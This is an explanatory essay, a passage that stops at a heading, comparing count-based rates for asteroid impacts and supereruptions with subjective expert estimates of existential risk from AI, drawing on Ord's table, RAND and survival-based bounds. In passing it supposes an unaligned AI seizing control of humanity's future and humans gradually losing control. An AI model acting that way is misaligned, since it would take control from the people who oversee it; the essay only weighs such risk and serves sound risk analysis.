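# Comparing natural hazard rates with subjective estimates of AI risk

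## The two kinds of number and where they are set side by side

Estimates of existential risk give the chance that some event will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some cover natural hazards, such as asteroids and supereruptions (volcanic eruptions that throw out more than about 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock), and others cover human-made ones, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. Researchers reach the natural figures partly by counting past events. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the AI figures rest on argument and expert judgement. Both kinds still appear in the same lists and format, and readers compare them line by line.

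The best-known list is Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The table gives his own estimates of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supereruptions | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
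| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Damage to the environment of other kinds | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Pandemics that arise naturally | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Pandemics from engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Human-caused risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
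| Remaining human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 | 17% |

"Unaligned" here means, roughly, that the AI's goals do not match human interests. Ord leaves naturally arising pandemics out of his total for natural risk because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases start and spread.

On these figures, AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as all natural risks combined and 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets. If the rows are treated as independent, they combine to about 18%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Making every natural row ten times larger would change that total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the AI row would lower it to about 13%. Ord acknowledges in the book that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, "which are among the least well understood".

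### What Ord claims for his numbers

Ord asks readers not to treat the figures as "completely objective" or precise. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, and he writes in the table's caption that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by a factor of about 3.2 at most. If the risk from AI is three times lower than Ord's estimate, at 1 in 30, and the total natural risk is three times higher, at 3 in 10,000, the risk from AI is still more than 100 times larger.

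It is odd, though, that the same factor-of-three margin applies to every row. Astronomers have orbits and craters to work from, but that margin looks narrow for a danger with no precedent. The possible error is also larger in one direction, since a figure of 1 in 10 could fall a hundredfold but can rise at most tenfold. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes how little hard evidence there is on unprecedented events, and says the total risk might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 6, depending on how sceptical one ought to be in such cases.

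Ord argues in the book that someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100 is not so far from his own estimate of 1 in 10, because it takes little evidence to move a person from one figure to the other. The calculation supports him, since the move requires only evidence that is about eleven times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it is not. But equally strong evidence against the danger would bring Ord down to 1 in 100, so his own estimate is also easy to move.

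Ord returned to the table in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He gave no new figures, explaining that the old ones were rounded off and "none of them have moved that far". He said that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up. For AI, he discussed the shift from game-playing systems to language models, the race between large companies and the new interest of governments. He called the picture mixed, with no clear direction for the overall risk.

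A natural figure can change in a different way, when someone corrects an error. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that eruptions the size of Toba's, in Indonesia some 74,000 years ago, happen once in 80,000 years. The correct number was once in 800,000 years, or 1 in 8,000 per century. The book's *Errata*, on its website, corrects the figure and two comparisons that depended on it. The 1 in 10,000 in Table 6.1 stands, because Ord derived it from the correct figure. Any reader who checked the endnote could have caught the error, but no endnote could show in the same way that the 1 in 10 for AI should have been 1 in 100.

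The natural rows combine counts with judgement, and the volcanic figures show how large the judgement can be. The 1 in 8,000 is the chance of an eruption, and the 1 in 10,000 is the chance that eruptions destroy humanity's future. If only Toba-sized eruptions mattered, the ratio would imply an 80% chance that such an eruption ends in permanent ruin, yet humans survived Toba. Rounding makes the 80% quite imprecise, and smaller, more common eruptions may account for part of the risk. But the step from eruption to ruin is still a judgement, because nobody has counted how often eruptions end civilisations. Even the amount of cooling after Toba is disputed. *Summary of The Precipice*, on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), reports estimates from 0.8 to 18 degrees Celsius, with the best ones around 1 to 2.

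### Frequency, chance and credence

People use the word "probability" for several different things. If someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets 508 heads, the relative frequency of heads in that run is 0.508. The physical chance of heads is a tendency of the coin and the way of tossing it. This tendency would exist even if nobody ever tossed the coin, and a long run of tosses is evidence about it. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Once the coin has landed and is covered by a hand, the physical chance that it shows heads is either 0 or 1, but anyone who has not looked should still have a credence of one half.

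An asteroid that astronomers have found and tracked will either hit the Earth on a given date or miss, and its orbit almost entirely determines which. If an agency announces odds of 1 in 5,000, it is reporting a credence calculated from the measurement error in the orbit, using a model that experts accept. Further observations move that credence towards 0 or 1. For asteroids that nobody has found yet, analysts use a frequency-based rate, which is a probability per unit of time estimated from counts of past events of the same kind.

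There is no relative frequency for an AI catastrophe. There may be a physical chance in some sense, but nobody has a trusted model of laboratories, governments and software from which to calculate it, so only credence is left. A credence reported as a risk figure because no adequate count or accepted model exists is a subjective estimate. Ord's 1 in 10 is one, and more have appeared since. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

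A data scientist used this difference to challenge Ord's table in an article for The Conversation, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*. A weather forecaster who gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain is calibrated if it rains after about a sixth of such forecasts, but extinction estimates can't be checked this way. Asteroid risk can at least be estimated from past impacts. The article cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, based on impacts on the Moon, that puts the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's asteroid estimate is 300 times higher, which may be partly because it also covers outcomes other than extinction.

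The article advises reading Ord's numbers as a ranking and putting little weight on the values, which discards too much information. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 5,000 and the risk from nature at 1 in 10,000 ranks the two as Ord does but would spend money very differently.

### Which disaster, and compared with what

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord includes permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophe seriously damages civilisation worldwide, but recovery may be possible. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt.

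Published figures mix these meanings. The title of the Conversation article includes both "human extinction" and the figure 1 in 6, but that figure covers all of Ord's outcomes. Harford reports forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. It puts the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. These forecasts are for global catastrophes, so comparing the 5% with Ord's 10% means comparing different events as well as different periods.

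The scope of the AI row is also unclear. Analysts can define an impact by the object's diameter, or an eruption by the volume of rock. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions people gradually handing over more and more power, and deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. He does not state how many of these his 1 in 10 estimate includes.

Ordinary reporting can blur the categories further. In September 2026, after a researcher quit Anthropic and warned of machines that humans could not control, Broad and Metz discussed AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and other dangers in a New York Times piece, *AI could possibly end humanity*. They report that NASA puts the risk this century of an asteroid impact that endangers human existence at "essentially zero". They also cite Ord for a 1 in 30 risk from "a pandemic", and Ord had described the figure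 the same way in his 2024 talk. In the table, 1 in 30 is the estimate for engineered pandemics only. The estimate for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000, so the word "pandemic" covers two risks that differ by a factor of more than 300.

To estimate a probability from past cases, an analyst needs a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question. For supereruptions, the obvious class is earlier eruptions above some volume, though analysts disagree about the cutoff. For AI, there is no obvious class. Candidates include powerful new technologies, none of which has killed everyone; past predictions of the end of the world, all wrong so far; and animals that met a more capable species. Each class suggests a very different probability, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

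This is why many analysts speak of deep uncertainty, meaning that they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. AI researchers disagree about the model itself, whereas asteroid specialists share a model and argue over its inputs. Broad and Metz quote Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who calls it "no contest" that an escaped virus is a bigger worry than an escaped AI. Hubinger, who works in the same field, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

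### Putting the figures on one clock

Even where the event is clear, the periods often differ, so the odds can't be compared directly. An older list of expert odds, Scientific American's *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse*, gives a supervolcano 1 in 100 over the next 1,000 years, nuclear war 1 in 30 over the next ten, and a giant asteroid impact 1 in 1 million over the next hundred.

The conversion is short. If an event has probability p in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of getting through a hundred of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times, and the chance of at least one event in a century is therefore

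1 − (1 − p)^100.

Nature (2013) reported at least 19 eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock in the past 13.5 million years. Dividing 19 by 13.5 million gives p of about 1.4 in a million per year. The inverse of that rate is the return period, the average time between events of that size, which here is about 710,000 years. With this p, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 7,100 over a century. Multiplying p by 100 gives practically the same answer for rates this small, but not for larger ones. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, not the 100% that multiplying would give.

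The same reasoning works for any period. Over one century, the Scientific American odds become about 1 in 1,000 for the supervolcano and 29% for nuclear war, and stay at 1 in 1 million for the asteroid. As printed, nuclear war looked about three times as likely as a supereruption. Over equal periods it is nearly 300 times as likely, if the ten-year rate for nuclear war holds for a hundred years, which is a strong assumption. The supervolcano figure is also about seven times what the Nature count gives for eruptions above the same volume, so figures for natural hazards can differ considerably too.

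### Dangers that continue and dangers that come once

The formula assumes that each year carries the same danger as the last. That is reasonable for asteroids but may be entirely wrong for AI, because the two may be different kinds of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, without any effort at deflection, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes. *State vs. step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already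 written of a "critical phase" brought on by accelerating technology.

People have a reason to reduce a state risk soon, because every year of exposure adds to it. With a step risk, the case for delay depends on whether more time would make the step safer.

Natural risk and AI risk can both be stated per century, but they may accumulate differently over time. A natural risk that stays at 1 in 10,000 per century comes to about 1% over a hundred centuries. If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI describes a single transition that humanity either survives or does not, it is still 1 in 10 over the same period. If it is a rate that recurs every century, survival over that period is almost impossible. Hubinger's figure has the same ambiguity over a shorter span. A 10% risk repeated every decade comes to about 65% over a century, but his claim does not imply that the danger repeats.

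AI does not fit the definition of a step risk perfectly, either. Misuse of powerful systems and the slow loss of control that Ord describes could both continue for as long as the systems exist, which would make them state risks. An estimate of AI risk might therefore need a one-off part and a continuing part, which a single figure per century can't show separately.

### The question

Whether two entries in such a table can be ranked, added or traded against each other when the evidence behind them differs this much depends on the operation, because some operations require more accurate numbers than others. Ranking AI above asteroids requires only that the order be right, and Ord's order easily holds within his own margin of error. Adding requires more accuracy, and his 1 in 6 is in effect a sum in which the subjective estimates are far larger than the estimates based on counts.

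Trading one risk against the other puts the most demand on the numbers, because it depends on their ratio. A government makes such a trade when it moves money from telescopes to AI safety, and so does anyone who argues for building advanced AI because it could protect humanity from natural hazards. On Ord's figures, a one-time 1 in 10 risk from AI is equivalent to roughly 105,000 years of exposure to natural hazards. If the AI risk were 1 in 1,000 instead, it would be equivalent to 1,000 years. Some philosophers and risk analysts hold that probabilities can be used this way whatever they are based on, while others think it is a mistake to put the two risks on the same scale at all.

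## Natural hazard rates from counted impacts and eruptions

Asteroid specialists estimate impact rates by counting the craters left by past impacts and by counting the asteroids now in orbit that could hit the Earth. The two methods share few assumptions, so when they agree on a rate, there is good reason to think it is roughly right.

### Craters and telescopes

To estimate an impact rate, researchers count the craters above a certain width on a surface of known age, such as a lunar plain that solidified three billion years ago. Dividing the count by the plain's area and age gives the rate of crater formation per square kilometre per year. Multiplying that by the Earth's surface area and correcting for its stronger gravity gives a rate for the Earth. The Moon is a better place to count because erosion, sediment and the sinking of old sea floor have destroyed most craters on Earth, and an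 impact in deep ocean may never leave one.

The researcher must then estimate the size of the object that made each crater, using a formula for crater width and assumptions about the object's speed, density and angle of approach. A mistake in the formula changes the estimated sizes but not the number of impacts. The resulting rate is an average over a very long time, and the recent rate may differ from it.

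Astronomers catalogue the asteroids that pass near the Earth and estimate how many they have missed. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026) reports that NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by December 2025. Astronomers can estimate how complete the catalogue is by checking how often a new search picks up objects they already know. If 90% of the large asteroids in a new search are already known, the catalogue holds roughly 90% of all large near-Earth asteroids, or somewhat less, since an asteroid that is hard to see once is usually hard to see again. Astronomers then multiply the estimated total by the average chance that one such object hits the Earth in a year. For example, 1,000 asteroids with a 1 in 500 million chance each would produce one impact every 500,000 years on average.

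Asteroid size is also hard to determine, because telescopes record brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) initially estimated the width of asteroid 2024 YR4 at 40 to 100 metres. At equal density, an asteroid at the top of that range has nearly 16 times the mass of one at the bottom.

Telescope surveys can also lower the risk estimate for a particular century below the long-run average that crater counts give for asteroids of a given size. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid and ruled out a collision for the next hundred years, it no longer contributes to the risk for that period. If they have done this for 95% of the asteroids of that size, the remaining risk is about a twentieth of the long-run rate. Comets from the outer solar system are the exception, because most of them are still too far away to catalogue.

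### From small bodies to large ones

Small asteroids hit far more often than large ones. When researchers plot impacts per year against size, with each step on both axes standing for a factor of ten, the points fall fairly close to a line. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to the formula

N(D) = k × D^(−b),

where N(D) is the number of impacts per year by objects at least D across, k sets the overall level and b sets how steeply the numbers fall. If b is 3, objects ten times as wide hit a thousand times less often. If b is 2, they hit a hundred times less often.

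*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives three points on this curve. The last two columns of the table below are calculated. The energies assume rock with a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre arriving at 20 kilometres per second. A megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT.

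| Diameter | Area of devastation | Average interval | Chance per century | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | A city | 100 years | 63% | 1.7 megatons |
| About 300 m | A country | 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1,700 megatons |
| About 3 km | The globe | 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 million megatons |

No single straight line fits all three points. The interval grows a thousandfold between 30 and 300 metres, so b is 3, but only a hundredfold between 300 metres and 3 kilometres, so b is 2. Extending the line from the two smaller sizes would predict a 3-kilometre impact once in 100 million years, which is ten times too rare. These are round numbers, and the true curve bends more gently. Even so, estimating the frequency of large impacts requires direct evidence about them. Extending the line beyond 3 kilometres with b at 2 gives a 10-kilometre impact about once in 110 million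 years. Geologists know of one around that size, which struck Mexico 66 million years ago and killed off most of the dinosaurs. A single event can't establish the rate, but this one is compatible with the estimate.

More recent planetary-defence figures agree with RAND's better for large objects than for small ones. ESA estimates that an asteroid of 40 to 100 metres hits Earth "every few thousand years". Interpolating between RAND's two smaller sizes gives an interval of about 240 years for objects of at least 40 metres and 3,700 years for objects of at least 100 metres. FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*, which draws on NASA, gives about 2,000 years for an object the size of a football field (roughly 100 metres). RAND's interval at 100 metres is therefore within a factor of two of the NASA-based figure, but its rate for the smallest objects looks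 too high, perhaps by as much as a factor of ten at 40 metres. This discrepancy matters when planning for damage to cities but has little effect on an estimate of existential risk.

FOX Weather's interval of a few million years for an object that could threaten civilisation agrees with RAND's curve once both use the same threshold. RAND's longer interval of 10 million years is for a body 3 kilometres across, and a smaller one might be enough. A large impact throws up dust, and soot from the fires that follow, and if enough of it stays in the upper atmosphere, harvests fail on every continent. Researchers commonly put the energy needed for this between 100,000 and 1 million megatons. At the density and speed assumed above, that means an asteroid between about 1.2 and 2.5 kilometres across, and RAND's curve gives an interval of 1.5 million to 7 million years for objects of at least those sizes.

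Nobody has observed an impact anywhere near that energy, so the threshold comes from climate models and from what scientists know of smaller explosions, fires and eruptions. A tenfold uncertainty in the energy produces less than a fivefold uncertainty in the rate, which is small for this subject, but the rate still depends partly on modelling, even though it appears to come from counting alone.

### How observations moved the odds for 2024 YR4

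The estimated chance that a tracked asteroid will hit the Earth can change within days. A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January 2025, ESA put the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.2%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day.

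The next day, NASA used new data to cut its estimate of the impact probability to 1.5%. By 24 February it was 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, according to the final notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave 0.001% a day later. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls the episode the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The earlier threat was Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, whose odds of impact briefly reached almost 3% in late 2004.

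Better data first raised the estimated probability of an impact and then brought it close to zero. Astronomers begin with a long region of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As observations shrink the region, the Earth fills a larger share of it and the probability rises, as ESA (2025) explained while the estimate was still increasing. If further observations then place the Earth outside the region, the probability falls close to zero.

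After the danger to the Earth had passed, there was still a chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier orbit estimate that put the asteroid about 269,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre along one axis, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. A lunar impact required a position between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres, a window 2,630 kilometres wide. If the errors are normally distributed, these figures imply an impact probability of about 4.2%, close to the 4.3% that NASA published. If new data had cut the error to 10,000 kilometres without moving the central estimate, the probability would have risen to 6.5%. With an error of 2,000 kilometres, it would have fallen to about 1 in 100,000.

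The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The new predicted position is 280,610 ± 720 kilometres, with an error 32 times smaller than before. The nearest edge of the window is now about 28 standard errors away. 2024 YR4 will pass about 22,900 ± 800 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and de Wit and colleagues also rule out any impact on the Earth for the next hundred years. NASA (2026) notes that the observations refined astronomers' knowledge of the orbit and that the orbit did not change. The new position is half a standard error from the centre of the old prediction.

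The 3.1% was a reasonable credence given the data of 18 February. If the method is sound, about 1 in 32 asteroids with such odds should hit, which anyone could check given many cases. New surveys may provide enough cases, because they will find many more objects of this size. de Wit and colleagues expect the bottleneck to be telescopes that can follow these objects up. The frequency-based rate for such objects is practically unchanged, because removing one asteroid from the list hardly changes the number still out there.

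### Why supereruption estimates differ by a factor of fifty

Volcanologists estimate the rate of supereruptions from past ones because they have no equivalent of a catalogue of incoming asteroids. Published return periods differ enormously. Most of these estimates use a definition of supereruption based on magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. An eruption of magnitude 8 therefore ejects 10^15 kilograms (a trillion tonnes) of material, which forms about 1,000 cubic kilometres of deposits.

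In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) compare their result with an earlier range from Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer (2004). RAND's assessment lists both and adds an ice-core estimate by Lin and colleagues.

| Estimate | Return period | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 0.22% to 0.014% |
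| Rougier and colleagues | 17,000 years (95% range 5,200 to 48,000) | 0.59% (1.9% to 0.21%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 14,300 years | 0.70% |
| Willis and colleagues | 15,000 years | 0.66% |

The earlier return period of about 710,000 years corresponds to the long end of the range from Mason and colleagues. The shortest estimate in the table is one-fiftieth as long. The difference reflects a change since 2004 in how researchers account for undiscovered eruptions, not an increase in volcanic activity.

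Mason and colleagues compiled 42 eruptions of magnitude 8 or more over 36 million years. Over that time, erosion, burial and mountain building remove or obscure deposits, so the count misses eruptions and overstates the return period. The 36 million years also include two bursts of unusually intense volcanism, so a single average may not describe the present rate well. Rougier and colleagues note that Mason's team recognised both problems.

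Rougier and colleagues started instead from a database of 1,379 eruptions in the past 100,000 years. They grouped these by magnitude and plotted each group's cumulative count over time. If the true rate is constant and the record is complete, the count rises in a straight line. A flatter line further back in time means that eruptions are missing from the record. For the smaller magnitudes, they discarded the older, patchy part of the record, which left mostly the last 2,000 years. They could not do this for the largest eruptions, because almost none would remain, so they kept the full 100,000 years and allowed for gaps.

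Rounding magnitudes down makes large eruptions look rarer than they are. Volcanologists tend to report whole-number magnitudes, and the database had entered 163 eruptions at the bottom of their class, so an eruption of magnitude 6.8 might appear as 6.0. Rougier and colleagues removed nearly all of these entries and grouped the remaining eruptions around whole numbers, so that most of the rounding still in the data would not move an eruption into another group.

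The rates then fell smoothly with magnitude, except in the group from 7.5 to 8.5, which contained only four eruptions, about a third of the number the curve suggested. Rougier and colleagues infer that perhaps eight more remain undiscovered, or fewer if some are already counted in the next lower group. An earlier paper, *Global database of large magnitude explosive eruptions for magnitude-frequency analysis*, makes that plausible. In its model, an eruption of magnitude 8 before AD 1 had only a 40% chance of entering a 10,000-year record. At that rate, four recorded eruptions would imply ten in total, and a 100,000-year record should miss an even larger share.

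The 17,000-year figure therefore depends partly on eruptions that nobody has found in the rock, and on using smaller eruptions to estimate the rate of larger ones. This is legitimate if supereruptions work the same way as ordinary eruptions, and RAND's assessment found no evidence of a fundamental difference in mechanism. But in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010) fitted a curve to eruptions since the last ice age and found that it failed when extended past magnitude 8, because it implied a maximum size much smaller than that of known eruptions. They concluded that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. Sparks also co-wrote the later paper that gave the 17,000-year figure, in which he and his colleagues acknowledge that smaller eruptions would be a poor guide if the mechanisms differ. The short return period therefore depends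 on a question that is still unresolved.

Ice cores provide a check on eruption counts based on rock deposits. A large eruption puts sulphur into the upper atmosphere, and some of it settles on both Greenland and Antarctica. Lin and colleagues looked for matching sulphur layers in the two ice sheets from between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. They found three at least as large as the one from Taupō in New Zealand, the most recent known supereruption. Taupō's layer is one of the three, and geologists have not found deposits from the other two eruptions. Dividing 51,000 years by three gives one eruption every 17,000 years, so the 14,300 in RAND's table must involve some further step.

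Sulphur is also an uncertain measure of size. According to RAND, the 2022 Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai eruption released about 2% as much sulphur as Pinatubo did in 1991, although the two were nearly equal on the explosivity scale. A sulphur-rich eruption below magnitude 8 could therefore be mistaken for a supereruption in the ice record. RAND's figure of 15,000 years is a rounded compromise between the rock and ice estimates. Their agreement is encouraging, but each estimate has a weakness that could have made it too short.

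### What three events can establish

Even a perfect record would leave a wide margin when the events are few. Suppose that geologists knew of exactly three supereruptions in the past 100,000 years and were certain that they had missed none. The obvious estimate of the return period is 100,000 divided by three, or about 33,000 years. But a different true rate could also have produced three events by luck. If eruptions occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

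P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!,

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

The highest rate that fits the data is μ = 8.77, at which three or fewer events would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lowest is μ = 0.619, at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 100,000 years by these values gives a 95% range for the return period of roughly 11,000 to 160,000 years. The chance per century is then between 0.06% and 0.9%, a fourteenfold spread even if the data contain no errors.

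More events narrow the range. The same calculation for 42 eruptions in 36 million years gives about 630,000 to 1.2 million years, which is less than a factor of two, but this range excludes every recent estimate in the table. The calculation accounts for chance variation in the number of eruptions but not for deposits that have eroded away, so a longer record can give a more precise but less accurate estimate. Rougier and colleagues accepted a ninefold range to reduce this bias.

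A return period is also easy to misread as a timetable. Under the Poisson model, the chance of a supereruption in the coming century is the same however long it has been since the last one, so the next is never overdue. Taupō erupted about 26,500 years ago. With a return period of 15,000 years, a gap of at least 26,500 years has a probability of 17%, which is unremarkable. Rougier and colleagues prefer to state an annual probability, partly because non-experts can misinterpret the return period.

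### Where the counting stops

RAND's rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years implies about a 0.66% chance of at least one in the next century. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from this cause at 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If both figures are right, about 1.5% of supereruptions, or 1 in 66, end in existential catastrophe. Neither Ord nor RAND states the 1.5%, which comes from dividing 0.01% by 0.66%.

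No count supports the 1.5%, which depends on the eruption rate used in the division. The ends of the range from Rougier and colleagues give about 0.5% and 5%, and a return period of 714,000 years gives 71%. Dividing Ord's figure by the rate of Toba-sized eruptions alone gave 80% earlier. Ord's table entry of 1 in 10,000 is therefore compatible with the view that civilisation would almost always survive a supereruption and with the view that it usually would not.

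There is some evidence about the consequences of a supereruption, but not enough to give a rate. RAND's assessment reports estimates of 10^12 to 10^13 kilograms of sulphur dioxide reaching the stratosphere, a tenfold range that doesn't include uncertainty about the effect on the weather. The cooling also depends on the volcano's latitude and perhaps on the season. Most deaths would come from the loss of food, and Willis and colleagues estimate hundreds of millions to billions of deaths. They have low confidence in that range because little peer-reviewed work supports it and many of the available numbers are speculation. Even if billions of people died, billions could survive, and volcanologists cannot tell from deposits whether the survivors could rebuild.

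Asteroid impacts are counted much better than eruptions, but the count likewise doesn't measure how likely an impact is to cause an existential catastrophe. RAND's rate implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of a 3-kilometre impact per century, and Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets is a tenth of that. Part of the reduction reflects asteroids that surveys have already found and ruled out, while smaller asteroids and comets add some risk back, so the tenth can't be read as the chance that a 3-kilometre impact would cause an existential catastrophe.

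Humans have lived through at least two supereruptions, Toba and Taupō, but two survivals do little to distinguish a small chance of ruin from one ten times as large. If the chance of ruin were 1.5% per eruption, humans would survive both with a probability of 97%. If it were 15%, they would still survive both with a probability of 72%.

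## Limits on natural risk from how long humans have survived

Estimates of natural risk made one hazard at a time may miss hazards that nobody has discovered, and nobody knows how often a large eruption or impact would kill everyone. Because no natural cause has wiped out humans so far, the age of the species limits the total risk from all of them, including the unknown ones. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes Ord's short version of the argument that the natural risk can't be as high as 1% per century, since humans would then have been very unlikely to survive 2,000 centuries. The chance would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion.

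### The calculation

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this into a limit on the yearly extinction rate. They assume that the chance of extinction in any one year is a constant, m, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species well. The chance of surviving T years is therefore (1 − m)^T. When m is small, this is practically equal to

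exp(−mT),

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set T at 200,000. With a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, mT is 2.3 and the chance of surviving that long is 10%. With a rate of 1 in 14,000, mT is 14.3 and the chance is less than one in a million.

| Extinction rate per year | Chance per century | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
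|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Ord's natural total) | 0.01% | 82% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are nearly certain that the true annual rate of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 14,000, and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%, close to the 1% and "probably" 0.1% that Ord gave in an earlier talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?* (2015).

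The last column gives the chance of survival if the rate is correct, not the chance that the rate is correct. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) notes that someone who began with a strong enough belief in a high rate could reasonably still hold it despite the evidence. Few people would start with a belief strong enough to outweigh odds of a million to one, but a much weaker belief could outweigh the 10% result.

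### The distance to Ord's figure

The firm limit of 0.7% per century is about 70 times Ord's total for natural risk, so survival alone does not establish that the risk is as low as he estimates. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said that the track record supports a figure of less than 1 in 2,000 per century. *Summary of The Precipice* gives the same number as a best guess and adds that one can be extremely confident that the risk is below 0.34%. Humans would have had a 37% chance of lasting this long if the risk were 1 in 2,000, and an 82% chance if it were Ord's 1 in 10,000, so the record favours his figure by only about two to one. His figure therefore also depends on estimates for separate hazards, including judgements about how many people would survive them. Even at the firm limit, natural risk would be about a fourteenth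 of his 1 in 10 estimate for AI.

The limit also applies only to extinction, whereas Ord's table includes the permanent collapse of civilisation. Civilisation did not exist for most of the past 200,000 years. If T is counted from the start of farming, about 12,000 years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival is 1 in 5,200 per year, or 1.9% per century. The distinction matters especially for supereruptions, because *Summary of The Precipice* attributes most of their existential risk to a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

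A longer record gives a tighter limit. The genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct humans, is about 2 million years old. Using that as T lowers the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to Ord's total. The longer record is a fair basis for limiting the risk of an asteroid impact that would have killed every kind of human at once. It is less suitable for a disease or a competitor, which could end one species and leave its relatives alive.

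### Other species

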